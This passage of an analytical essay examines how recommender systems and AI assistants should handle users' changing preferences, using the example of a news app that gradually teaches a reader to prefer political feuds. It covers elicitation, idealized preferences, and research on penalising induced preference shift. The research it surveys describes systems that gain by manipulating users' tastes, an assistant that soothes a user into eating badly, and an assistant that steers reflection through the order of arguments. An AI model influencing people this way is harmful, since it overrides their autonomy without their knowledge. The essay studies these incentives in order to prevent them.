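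The only evidence on the meta-preference question is a simulation. The thesis *What do you want to want?* (2022) models a recommender whose users can give corrective feedback about how they want their preferences to change. The feedback moved their preferences in the directions they asked for. It also made recommendations less accurate, as expected when a system serves tastes its users don't yet have, and made both recommendations and preferences much more uniform. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how tastes develop. Real people may find it harder to say what they want to want, and their tastes may not change in the way they ask.

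### Asking again later

The reader answers on Sunday night, before she has had a chance to use or miss what the app left out. Delayed elicitation means asking people to judge an interaction again later, preferably once its consequences are visible. It could matter a great deal for chatbots, whose users often give a thumbs-up before acting on the advice.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tried this with eight people over two weeks. A browser extension prompted them to rate a conversation with a chatbot soon after it happened. If they later opened an email on a similar subject, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, the extension showed them the conversation and prompted them to rate it again. Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

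Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. Interviews suggested why. One participant, relying on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, had confidently emailed colleagues about it, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful and found parts of it confusing.

The interviews are more persuasive than the statistics. Of the five ratings tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, and most of the conversations concerned homework. Hindsight may also have affected the later ratings, since people who learn that an answer was wrong can come to believe they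 doubted it all along.

Even with better evidence, a delayed question about one interaction would detect only some forms of the gap between stepwise and reflective endorsement. It would help a reader who approves of a change on Sunday night and changes her mind by Monday morning, but not one whose weekly losses are too small to notice, because waiting two days doesn't make a week's loss any larger. The app would need to ask the second reader about a pattern over time, and it could delay that question too, by asking on a Monday morning about the past month.

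### Why the answers can mislead

People's answers depend on how they are asked. The news reader might say yes to both "Did you enjoy the livelier stories this month?" and "Did you miss the council reports?", and an app could use the two answers to justify opposite changes. In research that Chen and colleagues review, people who saw a predicted rating gave ratings closer to it, and people rated the same item differently on different occasions.

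People's answers also change when the question stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the cases within and across sessions over up to two weeks. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. Choosing a news mix involves similar trade-offs, though with much less at stake.

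Some of these changes are mistakes, and others may be improvements. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but that a record of choices cannot show which case applies. They recommend asking people for their reasons.

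A problem that is harder to fix is that people may report what sounds respectable. This is one reason economists have traditionally preferred to study choices. In Khambatta's experiment, the recommendation based on ideal preferences was more likely to be an article of personal finance tips, and the one based on actual preferences was more likely to be a story about a paternity scandal. Participants may have felt they ought to call the finance article time well spent. They also said they would pay more for the service that recommended it, but they did not actually have to pay.

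Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this pressure by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants found their feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds contained more reliable sources. But it is easy to choose serious news for a stranger, and the study excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the conflict is.

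Finally, the system may have shaped the answers. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking affects which accounts people come across and decide to follow, so even a feed of only followed accounts partly reflects earlier rankings. Compass bases some of its suggested preferences on what people have been watching. If the news app did the same in August, it might suggest "more political feuds" to the reader, and she might sincerely agree.

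### What better questions can and cannot repair

Supporters of asking can reply that most of these objections apply to a single, badly timed question. Repetition reduces random error. Suppose the reader departs from her settled view 20% of the time, the top of the range for the kidney cases. If the app asks her once, the chance of a wrong answer is 20%. If it asks five times and uses the majority answer, the chance falls to about 6%, provided that her errors are independent. Spacing the questions out makes independence more likely, because the same bad mood won't affect every answer. Varying the wording helps reduce framing effects, and asking about patterns helps detect small losses that accumulate.

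The app would need to record when she gave each answer. If she asks for council reports all spring and feuds all autumn, averaging her answers over the year would make it look as if she wants a bit of both and hide the change in her tastes.

Asking her repeatedly does not correct an error she makes every time. If she thinks that an educated person ought to want council reports, she may ask for them in all five answers and then not read them. The app can compare her answers with her behaviour, but if they differ, Ekstrand and Willemsen's two possibilities arise again. She may have described her wishes wrongly, or she may want to live up to them and be failing.

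Asking more questions also makes more work for users, who already answer few of them. Platforms deal with this by predicting the answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of content-ranking experts who agreed that many platforms train models on survey answers about single items and use the predictions to rank posts. This extends a few users' answers to everyone, but a predicted answer is still an inference from behaviour, and questions about single items are the least able to detect a gap between approving each step and approving the result.

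Even when people answer fully and sincerely, a system still has to turn their answers into a ranking. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes interviews that helped users state preferences they had left out when writing their own instructions. The users approved the longer lists but did not prefer the resulting feeds. The interviews had not established which preferences mattered most, so the researchers added a step in which users rank them. The news reader can say she wants council reports, foreign news and some fun without saying which to leave out when she has only ten minutes.

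The hardest case is still when her wants have changed. In January she tells the app she doesn't want to become fond of political feuds, but in December she says she is fond of them and glad of it. Both answers may be sincere and well considered, and the app may have asked the same careful question each time. It could show her the January answer and ask again, which would at least tell her that she had changed, but she would still be answering with her December wants. To give the January answer any authority over the December one, the app's designers would need a standard other than what she now says, such as what she would want if she understood both ways of reading the news and had time to think.

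## The view that systems should serve what people would want on reflection

On the third view, the app should serve the news reader's idealized preference, even where that differs from both her January and December answers. Her clicks and answers are evidence about that preference, and the app can set them aside when they are poor evidence.

### Where the view comes from

One part of this view comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug, also wants to leave it alone, and wants to act on the second desire. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt calls the wish to act on a particular desire a "second-order volition", which is one kind of meta-preference.

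The same essay also describes a willing addict, who would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not welfare, and he didn't ask how this addict came to be willing. By December the news reader is in much the same position. She likes feuds and likes liking them, so checking for a conflict between her desires and her second-order volitions would reveal none.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tested desires against facts instead. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the moments when it matters. For example, each time she went to read about a feud, the reader might picture the council vote she was about to miss.

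In two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, Peter Railton changed the question to what a fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton's version suits news better than simply asking what a fully informed person would want for herself. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a newspaper, but she might still want her less informed self to read one.

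*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should aim to satisfy people's idealized preferences. Its first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls "volition". Under the full proposal, the AI would act on what all of humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, so far as those wishes agree.

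The clause about the people we wish we were resembles Frankfurt's idea. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong when Fred gets box A. Fred is disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen box B, he wanted the diamond and only guessed at the box, and he would have chosen box B had he known. All four are true of Fred, but only the last two are true of Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly. She isn't disappointed and has no regrets, so nothing went wrong by the first two descriptions. But she had wanted to eat well, and she would have refused the assistant had she known what it would do. Much of the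 appeal of idealizing comes from cases like Fred's, in which a person lacks only one fact they need to get something they already want.

### Why it seems to close the gap

Write I(θ) for the evaluative state that someone would reach by reflecting under good conditions, starting from θ. On this view, a system should bring about a trajectory τ such that, for every available alternative τ′:

τ ≽ τ′, judged from I(θ).

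If the system succeeds, the idealized person cannot prefer some other available trajectory. The gap between approving the steps and approving the whole closes by definition, provided that the idealized person does the judging. (Carroll and colleagues call an objective that gives one set of standards authority over all the others a "privileged reward".)

The view that systems should serve what people would want on reflection does not specify where that reflection starts. This makes no difference when small losses accumulate, because an informed reader would know what a year of small changes adds up to. It also matters little when she is tired on Sunday, because on reflection she would judge as clearly as she would on Monday morning.

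The choice of which preferences to idealize matters a great deal when the app has changed what she wants. In January she would have refused ten feuds a day, but by December she would refuse to give them up. Neither preference rests on a factual mistake, so more information may not change either one. If it doesn't, the idealized January reader, I(θ₀), rejects the December mix, while the idealized December reader, I(θ₅₂), endorses it. The app then has to choose between two idealized readers instead of two actual ones.

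A defender could answer that the December reader would also learn how the app had changed her, and might then disown the new taste. She might, but people often keep a taste after discovering that they owe it to an older brother or a clever advertisement.

This view also has a practical problem, because nobody can observe I(θ) and the app has to rely on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the reader gets a mix that neither she nor her idealized self wants. Her complaints would normally reveal the mistake, but this view always gives a reason to discount them as unreflective.

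### Who the fully informed person would be

Philosophers had raised doubts about idealized preferences before anyone proposed building them into machines. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questioned whether one mind could hold all the information needed to compare possible lives. To compare two lives properly, a person must know what each is like from the inside, and a description won't convey that to someone who has experienced nothing similar. She could try living one life after another, but the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. In one of Sobel's examples, someone who remembers other ways of life can't find out what it is like to be an Amish person who knows little about them.

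Sobel also considers wiping the person's memory between lives and restoring all her memories at the end. She would then begin each life without memories of the others. But she would finish with memories formed under different tastes, and she would have to weigh them using whatever tastes she had by then.

This objection is strongest when the choice is between whole lives. To choose between two news mixes, the reader may need to try each for only a month, and her memory of the first month is a decent guide. But she can't be bored by feuds and eager for the next one at the same time, and the same story strikes her differently in each state.

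Connie Rosati's objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) applies even if one mind could hold all the information. How people interpret information depends on their character, and taking in so much of it would change their character. The actual person might reasonably ask why the opinion of this idealized self, who is now a stranger to her, should govern her life. Sobel adds that the idealized self might regard the actual one much as we would regard ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that such a life was hardly worth living.

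*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would die out. With enough teaching, the hunter might come to care about the scientist's question, but it would be odd to say he had wanted the answer all along.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a related challenge. If a person's wants determine what is good for her, why look past the wants she has now? The question is easy to answer in Fred's case, because he already wants the diamond and the information only shows him where it is. That answer doesn't cover the hunter, because his education gives him a new aim.

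Yudkowsky partly anticipated these worries with "distance", his measure of how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person today. The distance is short for the diamond, because Fred would agree at once. It is medium for the plan to kill Steve, because Fred would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious to him. At long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

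Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend in everyday life should stay close to what the friend already accepts, because they predict badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard their argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky would not apply this rule to a genie. He thinks giving Fred a genie that would warn him about a deadly wish and then grant it is little better than shooting him. How far a system should go beyond what people accept today therefore depends partly on how much damage their mistakes could do with its help.

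### Reflection as a series of approved steps

Even a person who completely trusts her own reflection has to reflect in steps. She considers one argument, changes her mind a little, and then judges the next argument from her new position. She approves each change as she makes it, just as she would during a year with the news app. Where she ends up can depend on the order in which she considers the arguments.

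Suppose the reader is deciding whether the app should keep following her enjoyment. The leisure argument is that news is how she relaxes and nobody else should judge what she enjoys. The civic argument is that the council's decisions affect her neighbours and hardly anyone is watching. Her leaning starts at 0, and a positive number means she favours the feuds while a negative number means she favours the council. Each argument moves her 3 points in its direction if she is undecided or already leans that way, but only 1 point if she leans the other way.

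| Order of arguments | After the first | After the second | After reviewing both again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leisure, then civic | +3 | +2 | +4 |
| Civic, then leisure | −3 | −2 | −4 |

The last column is the same whichever argument she reviews first. If she starts at +2, for example, the civic argument moves her to +1 and the leisure argument then moves her to +4. Each further review of both arguments strengthens her existing leaning by 2 points. She can reach opposite verdicts from the same two arguments, and neither will change however often she reviews them.

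This happens because an argument's force depends on what she already thinks. If the leisure argument always added 3 points and the civic argument always subtracted 3, she would end at the same place in either order. Such dependence is sometimes a bias that good conditions for reflection would remove, but it can also be reasonable. Someone who has concluded that news is leisure has a reason to give less weight to a duty to follow the news. Judging new considerations by what one already accepts is a large part of reflection, so a rule against it would exclude much of the process that the view idealizes.

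An assistant that helps people reflect has to raise one argument first. If it always raised the leisure argument before the civic one, it would lead this reader to the feuds without telling her anything false, and she would approve of every step.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses the general view that what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value. Carlsmith had treated this view as something like a best guess about ethics, but describes three problems with it. The example illustrates the first, indeterminacy, because the idea of reflection does not determine which of the two verdicts to use.

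The second problem is circularity. The reader could try to choose between them by using the order of arguments that her idealized self would recommend, but she has two candidates for that self, and each might recommend the order that produced her. The third problem is passivity. Someone always trying to work out what a future self would value may never take part in deciding what to value, even though those decisions help determine who the future self will be. Carlsmith concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, idealized values are ill-suited to serve as a privileged and authoritative standard. One assumption that would help is that nearly all careful reflection leads to the same values.

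*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) proposes deliberately using a chain of approved steps. The report is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, for instance that someone has tampered with a camera that shows a happy scene. It also proposes using delegation to decide which distant futures are good, since people today may not understand the considerations involved. A person today chooses which of several slightly later selves to trust, such as one who has spent a little longer learning and thinking in safe conditions. That self chooses the next, and so on, until someone in the chain understands enough to judge the future in question.

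This partly answers Sobel's and Rosati's objections, because no one has to absorb everything at once and each delegate closely resembles the one before. An AI that honestly reported what it knew could also warn people against delegating to a version of themselves that someone had manipulated.

But even if each self in the chain trusts the next, the first need not trust the last and may never have judged it, just as the news reader never compared December with January on any of her Sundays. Small risks also add up. Suppose each self has a 99% chance of choosing a successor who keeps what mattered to the self before. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of 100 handovers without an error is about 37%, and the chance of a year of daily handovers without one is under 3%.

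Christiano and his co-authors can reply that later selves are wiser and may notice earlier errors. This is a reasonable hope for mistakes of fact. But if a delegate has lost interest in something the first self cared about, later delegates may see nothing to repair. The first self could ask to inspect the last one and veto a result that appals her, but she set up the chain because she couldn't understand everything the last self would know.

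### Two replies from defenders

If different ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions, a system could act only on the conclusions that many of them share. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes overlaying all the stable conclusions that humanity might reach by reflecting, then acting on what has the most coherent support among them. For one news reader, the system would look for what her possible idealized selves agree on. They disagree about feuds, but they probably all want her to know that the app has changed the mix, to be able to get the January mix back, and to read true stories. This approach therefore works better for setting limits on the app than for deciding what goes at the top of the page.

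Testing whether different paths of reflection agree also requires a list of the paths that count. If the list includes sleepless weeks with a persuasive cult leader, the paths may agree on nothing, and excluding those weeks requires us to judge first what good reflection is. Paths can also agree because they share a starting point. If every path starts from the reader as she is in December, they may all favour feuds because the app had already changed her.

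*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes two further safeguards. When people's volitions are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. It should also give a prediction more weight as a reason to stop something than as a reason to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to prevent people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

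On the same principle, the chance that the reader will regret her December mix could justify a warning, or a button that restores the January mix, much more easily than it could justify a page full of council reports. The distinction is less helpful for ranking stories. She has only half an hour to read, so whenever the app holds back a story about a feud, it also promotes another story.

The other reply is to give up the claim that there is a single idealized preference to discover. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues in a lecture abstract that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. An idealized verdict might be what makes something good for a person, or it might only be useful advice. The second role fits Carlsmith's conclusion that people can consult their hypothetical selves, but that those selves have no authority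 until the actual person gives it to them.

Order matters less if reflection is only a guide. The reader could hear from both of her idealized selves, learn that reflection might lead her to either position, and take that into account when she chooses. But the view then no longer rules out by definition a gap between approving each step and approving the result, because she can follow or ignore the advice at every step and still reject the result.

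### How AI developers use the idea

Two leading AI companies now use versions of this view in documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Carlsmith is the same philosopher discussed earlier. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, so the wording can affect what the model does.

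In the January 2026 text, acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. Claude should also be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

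Askell and colleagues also set limits on this kind of inference. They say Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Within those limits, they leave much to the model's judgement, and the passage on reliance doesn't specify how much reflection counts or whether the user's earlier or later self should do it. A student who has Claude write all her code for a year might endorse that in her first month, regret it during an exam, and endorse it again in a job where nobody writes code by hand.

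OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The first of the Model Spec's five values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

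*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, quotes the most relevant passage at length. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, GPT can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what people really want replaces their judgement with its own.

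Both companies ask their models to think about what a person would want on reflection, but stop well short of letting them simply act on the answer. OpenAI is more explicit about what the model should do next. As Mowshowitz reads the document, GPT should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it, which is the rule Yudkowsky recommended for friends and rejected for genies. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still keeps some firm limits where people need protection, and that it admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

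OpenAI leaves GPT to judge which considerations to raise, when, and in what order. The model can draw on earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what someone intends, which could help it notice a pattern that no single conversation would show. But the model may already have helped change the wants that those records describe.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case, because the sender could probably decide whether to send it after a night's sleep, and their values would be the same in the morning. If someone's values have shifted over a year of conversations, a model that helps them reflect must choose what to remind them of, and that choice may shift their values again.

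## The view that a system's influence on preferences should be limited or governed

By December the news reader enjoys political feuds. Suppose her neighbour enjoys them just as much, because she took a job in a politician's office that year and got to know the people involved. Designers who look only at what the two women choose, say they want, or would want after more thought may find no difference between them. On the fourth view, they differ in an important way because their tastes changed differently. An app adjusted the reader's news every week in response to her clicks, and that may be wrong even if she is now as content as her neighbour.

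Some supporters of this view want to remove a system's influence on preferences, or at least stop rewarding the system for exerting it. Others think this influence is unavoidable and often welcome, and want to govern it.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

An app that tries to predict clicks can improve its score by learning more about what its readers like, or because its readers become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a measure of accuracy rewards both. Even if nobody intends it, readers with unusual tastes may leave, and those who stay may come to like whatever the app shows them.

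One proposed safeguard is to make the system "myopic", meaning that training rewards it only for immediate results. Changing someone's tastes often means losing a few clicks now to gain more later, and training that rewards only the next click doesn't encourage that trade-off.

Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a small game in which a system either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Over many rounds, steady cooperation averages 0 points per round and steady defection averages −½. A short-sighted system should defect anyway, and the designers want it to, because cooperating in this test stands for investing in changing the user.

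With ordinary training, the systems almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each copy was still short-sighted, but those that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when copies were compared, so they were kept and copied. With large populations, the systems often ended up cooperating. Q-learning, another standard method, failed the test in three of five runs even without this selection. Its successive actions were usually the same, so it could attribute a reward to its current cooperation when its cooperation in the previous round had produced it.

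The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender, whose users grew more interested in any topic it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and also made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each copy between separate groups of users, so that it would not benefit from its earlier choices. This worked well in the game but not in the recommender. Companies routinely compare versions of a product and keep the one that performs best, so they could end up selecting a news app for its long-term influence even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

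### When short-sightedness does harm

Even a perfectly short-sighted system can harm its users. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that describes Alice and her assistant also gives clickbait as an example. Readers click on a sensational headline, find that the story doesn't live up to it, and lose trust in the app.

Suppose that, among 100 readers who trust the app, an honest headline gets 10 clicks and clickbait gets 15. Among 100 disappointed readers, an honest headline gets 5 and clickbait gets 7. A system that optimizes only for clicks on the next headline will choose clickbait in both cases. Once the clickbait has disappointed readers, the system gets 7 clicks per headline, when honest headlines would have kept it at 10. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

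But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people slowly, for example by teaching a reader to like feuds, and more time to benefit from that influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to prevent every kind of harmful influence.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

Designers could instead let a system plan ahead but penalise it for shifting people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a short early account of this approach, presents it as an alternative to "artificially stifling" what systems can do. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give the full version in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

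Their method starts with records of what past recommenders offered people and what those people picked. From these records, they train a model to estimate a user's current preferences and how those preferences are likely to change. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they train the model by testing how well its estimates predict the user's next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply such an assumption.

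The designers can then forecast how a new recommender would change a user's preferences before releasing it. They simulate the user's response to its first offer, add that response to the user's history, simulate the next response, and so on.

Carroll and colleagues need a baseline to judge the forecast against. Ideally, it would be how someone's preferences would develop if they could see everything available and fully controlled the process. Since nobody has data on such people, the researchers use the preferences a person would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

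Let aₜ be the item a user picks at time t, and let U(a; θ) be its value to someone in evaluative state θ. Write βₜ for the state the user would have reached by then under the random recommender. The penalised recommender maximises the total over time of

U(aₜ; θₜ) + U(aₜ; θ₀) + U(aₜ; βₜ).

An ordinary recommender maximises only the first term, the item's value to the user as she is now. The other two terms reward items that would also have suited her at the start or under the baseline. Designers can weight the terms differently, but the experiments used equal weights.

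The experiments used simulated users, who drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The researchers deliberately gave the recommenders something to exploit, by making users with certain preferences more predictable. The table gives the average total value of the items that users picked, judged from each of the three states:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Baseline preferences |
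| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender served users' current preferences best, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced the value by current preferences by about 30%. As expected, the penalised recommender did well on the other two measures, because its training rewarded it for them.

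When designers have only the learned model of users to work with, they can train recommenders on it. Recommenders trained this way had a true total score across the three measures of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model's estimate of the second score was 7.17. Designers relying on the model would therefore have correctly identified the safer recommender, but would have overestimated the score of the one without the penalty by about a factor of two.

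The weakest part of the proposal is its baseline, a reader who receives random stories. Random stories could change her tastes too, so the baseline may not show what her tastes would be without the app. The penalty also treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so an app would lose points for teaching her to love court reporting as well as for teaching her to love feuds. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they sensibly treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate.

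### Ignoring gains made through changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose letting the system affect people's preferences but giving it no credit for doing so. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what a system should aim for there and deliberate action could easily damage it.

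For each possible action a, designers choose a default action ā for comparison, such as a random recommendation. Let θ(a) and θ(ā) be the ways the reader's preferences would develop after each, and let R be the total number of clicks the app gets. Then:

ordinary score of a = R(a, θ(a))

path-specific score of a = R(a, θ(ā)).

If seeing a feud today would lead the reader to click on more feuds next month, the ordinary score includes those extra clicks. The path-specific score leaves them out, because it is calculated as if her tastes developed the way they would under the default.

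Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot-like agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores each plan as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

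The agent also has no incentive to help the person out of the water. Similarly, a news app trained this way has no incentive to change or protect the reader's tastes. Krueger and colleagues think this indifference is often better than an incentive to preserve preferences, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

Indifference is safe only if the system's side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested their method in the simulated recommender that Krueger's team had built. The method slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a random recommender changed users' interests somewhat, because the simulation makes people like whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes those interests faster because it shows people the same topics more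 often.

An app with no incentive to change the news reader could still have led her to ten feuds a day, just by giving her a little more of what she had opened the week before. Someone who thinks such an app wronged her must object to its effects or to its designers' carelessness, since no part of the app aimed to manipulate her.

The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation because it requires estimating how the reader would respond to a month of feuds if the feuds had not changed her tastes. No experiment can produce such a reader, so the estimate depends on a causal model of how her tastes form.

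### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will always influence what people want. In their approach, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change the person. They also distinguish the system's actions from the setting in which it acts. In the news app, the stories it picks are actions, while the Sunday question and the page layout are part of the setting. Designers and institutions control the setting, so they share responsibility for its effects even if the system is trained faultlessly.

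One of the limits is reflective endorsement. Let D(τ; θₙ) measure how dissatisfied a person is with the whole trajectory τ, judged from her final evaluative state. In the constraint that Kanwal and Tran propose, a system may follow only policies for which

D(τ; θₙ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. This deals well with small losses that accumulate, because the reader's December verdict will show that the system has broken the constraint. A limit on preference change alone would miss the problem, because her preferences never changed.

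The constraint is much weaker when the system has helped to shape θₙ, because the system can then satisfy it either by treating the person well or by making her easy to please. Alice's assistant made her easy to please, and she ended up with no complaint.

The other constraints close some of these loopholes. Bounded influence limits how far the system may move someone from a baseline. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. The constraint requires that

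Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t.

As written, the second condition limits how far preferences can move from a baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Suppose the distance is the number of daily feuds the reader has come to like, and her baseline is none. If δ is 2, the app must stop at two feuds, however slowly it got there. That strictness is useful because a limit on weekly change alone would let the app change her preferences by any amount in small enough steps.

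The total, B, has an odder effect because it counts the distance again every week, so a lasting change keeps using up the allowance. A reader who learned to love chess columns in January would use more of the allowance by December than one who was obsessed with feuds for a few weeks and then recovered.

Epistemic integrity requires that a system not be expected to increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. Alice's assistant could violate this requirement if it soothed her by making her think her diet was harmless, but an app that led the reader to feuds using only true stories would not violate it.

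Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from momentary wants to abstract values. On its own, it could reward the wrong change, because the reader would become more coherent if she read less about feuds, but also if she stopped caring about the council.

The last constraint, empowerment, applies when the system is unsure what someone wants or when those wants are unstable. The system should then keep the person's options open, including the option of developing different preferences later. For the news app, that might mean keeping the January mix available and continuing to show some council reports, so the reader keeps the background knowledge she needs to enjoy them.

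Together, the constraints cover more cases than any one of them alone. But they are still a sketch that nobody has tested on a working system, and Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the distance measures, the limits and the baseline. They also warn that comparison with no intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A system that left such preferences alone would satisfy the limit on influence but might not help the person.

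### What makes influence legitimate

A good teacher may change a student far more than a slot machine changes a gambler, so the amount of influence does not determine whether it is acceptable. Philosophers have looked instead at how a preference came about.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes how people, like the fox in the fable, can stop wanting what they can't get without choosing or noticing the change. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible and from learning from experience. If the news app stopped offering council reports and the reader stopped missing them, her contentment would be weak evidence that the change had been good for her.

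Elster suggests distinguishing adaptation from learning by restoring the missing option. Someone who had merely adapted will tend to want it again, while someone who has tried both and learned which she prefers will not. The app could bring back the council reports for a month and record whether the reader returns to them. The test isn't conclusive, because an adapted taste can persist out of habit even after the option returns.

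In his 1991 essay *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. She must also have been able to reflect properly and not have been deceiving herself. The news reader paid attention to each weekly change but never to the process as a whole, so the test is whether she would have objected if a chart in March had shown her where the changes were heading. The app's designers could find out by showing her the chart, but they would need to do so early, before her new tastes began to shape her answer.

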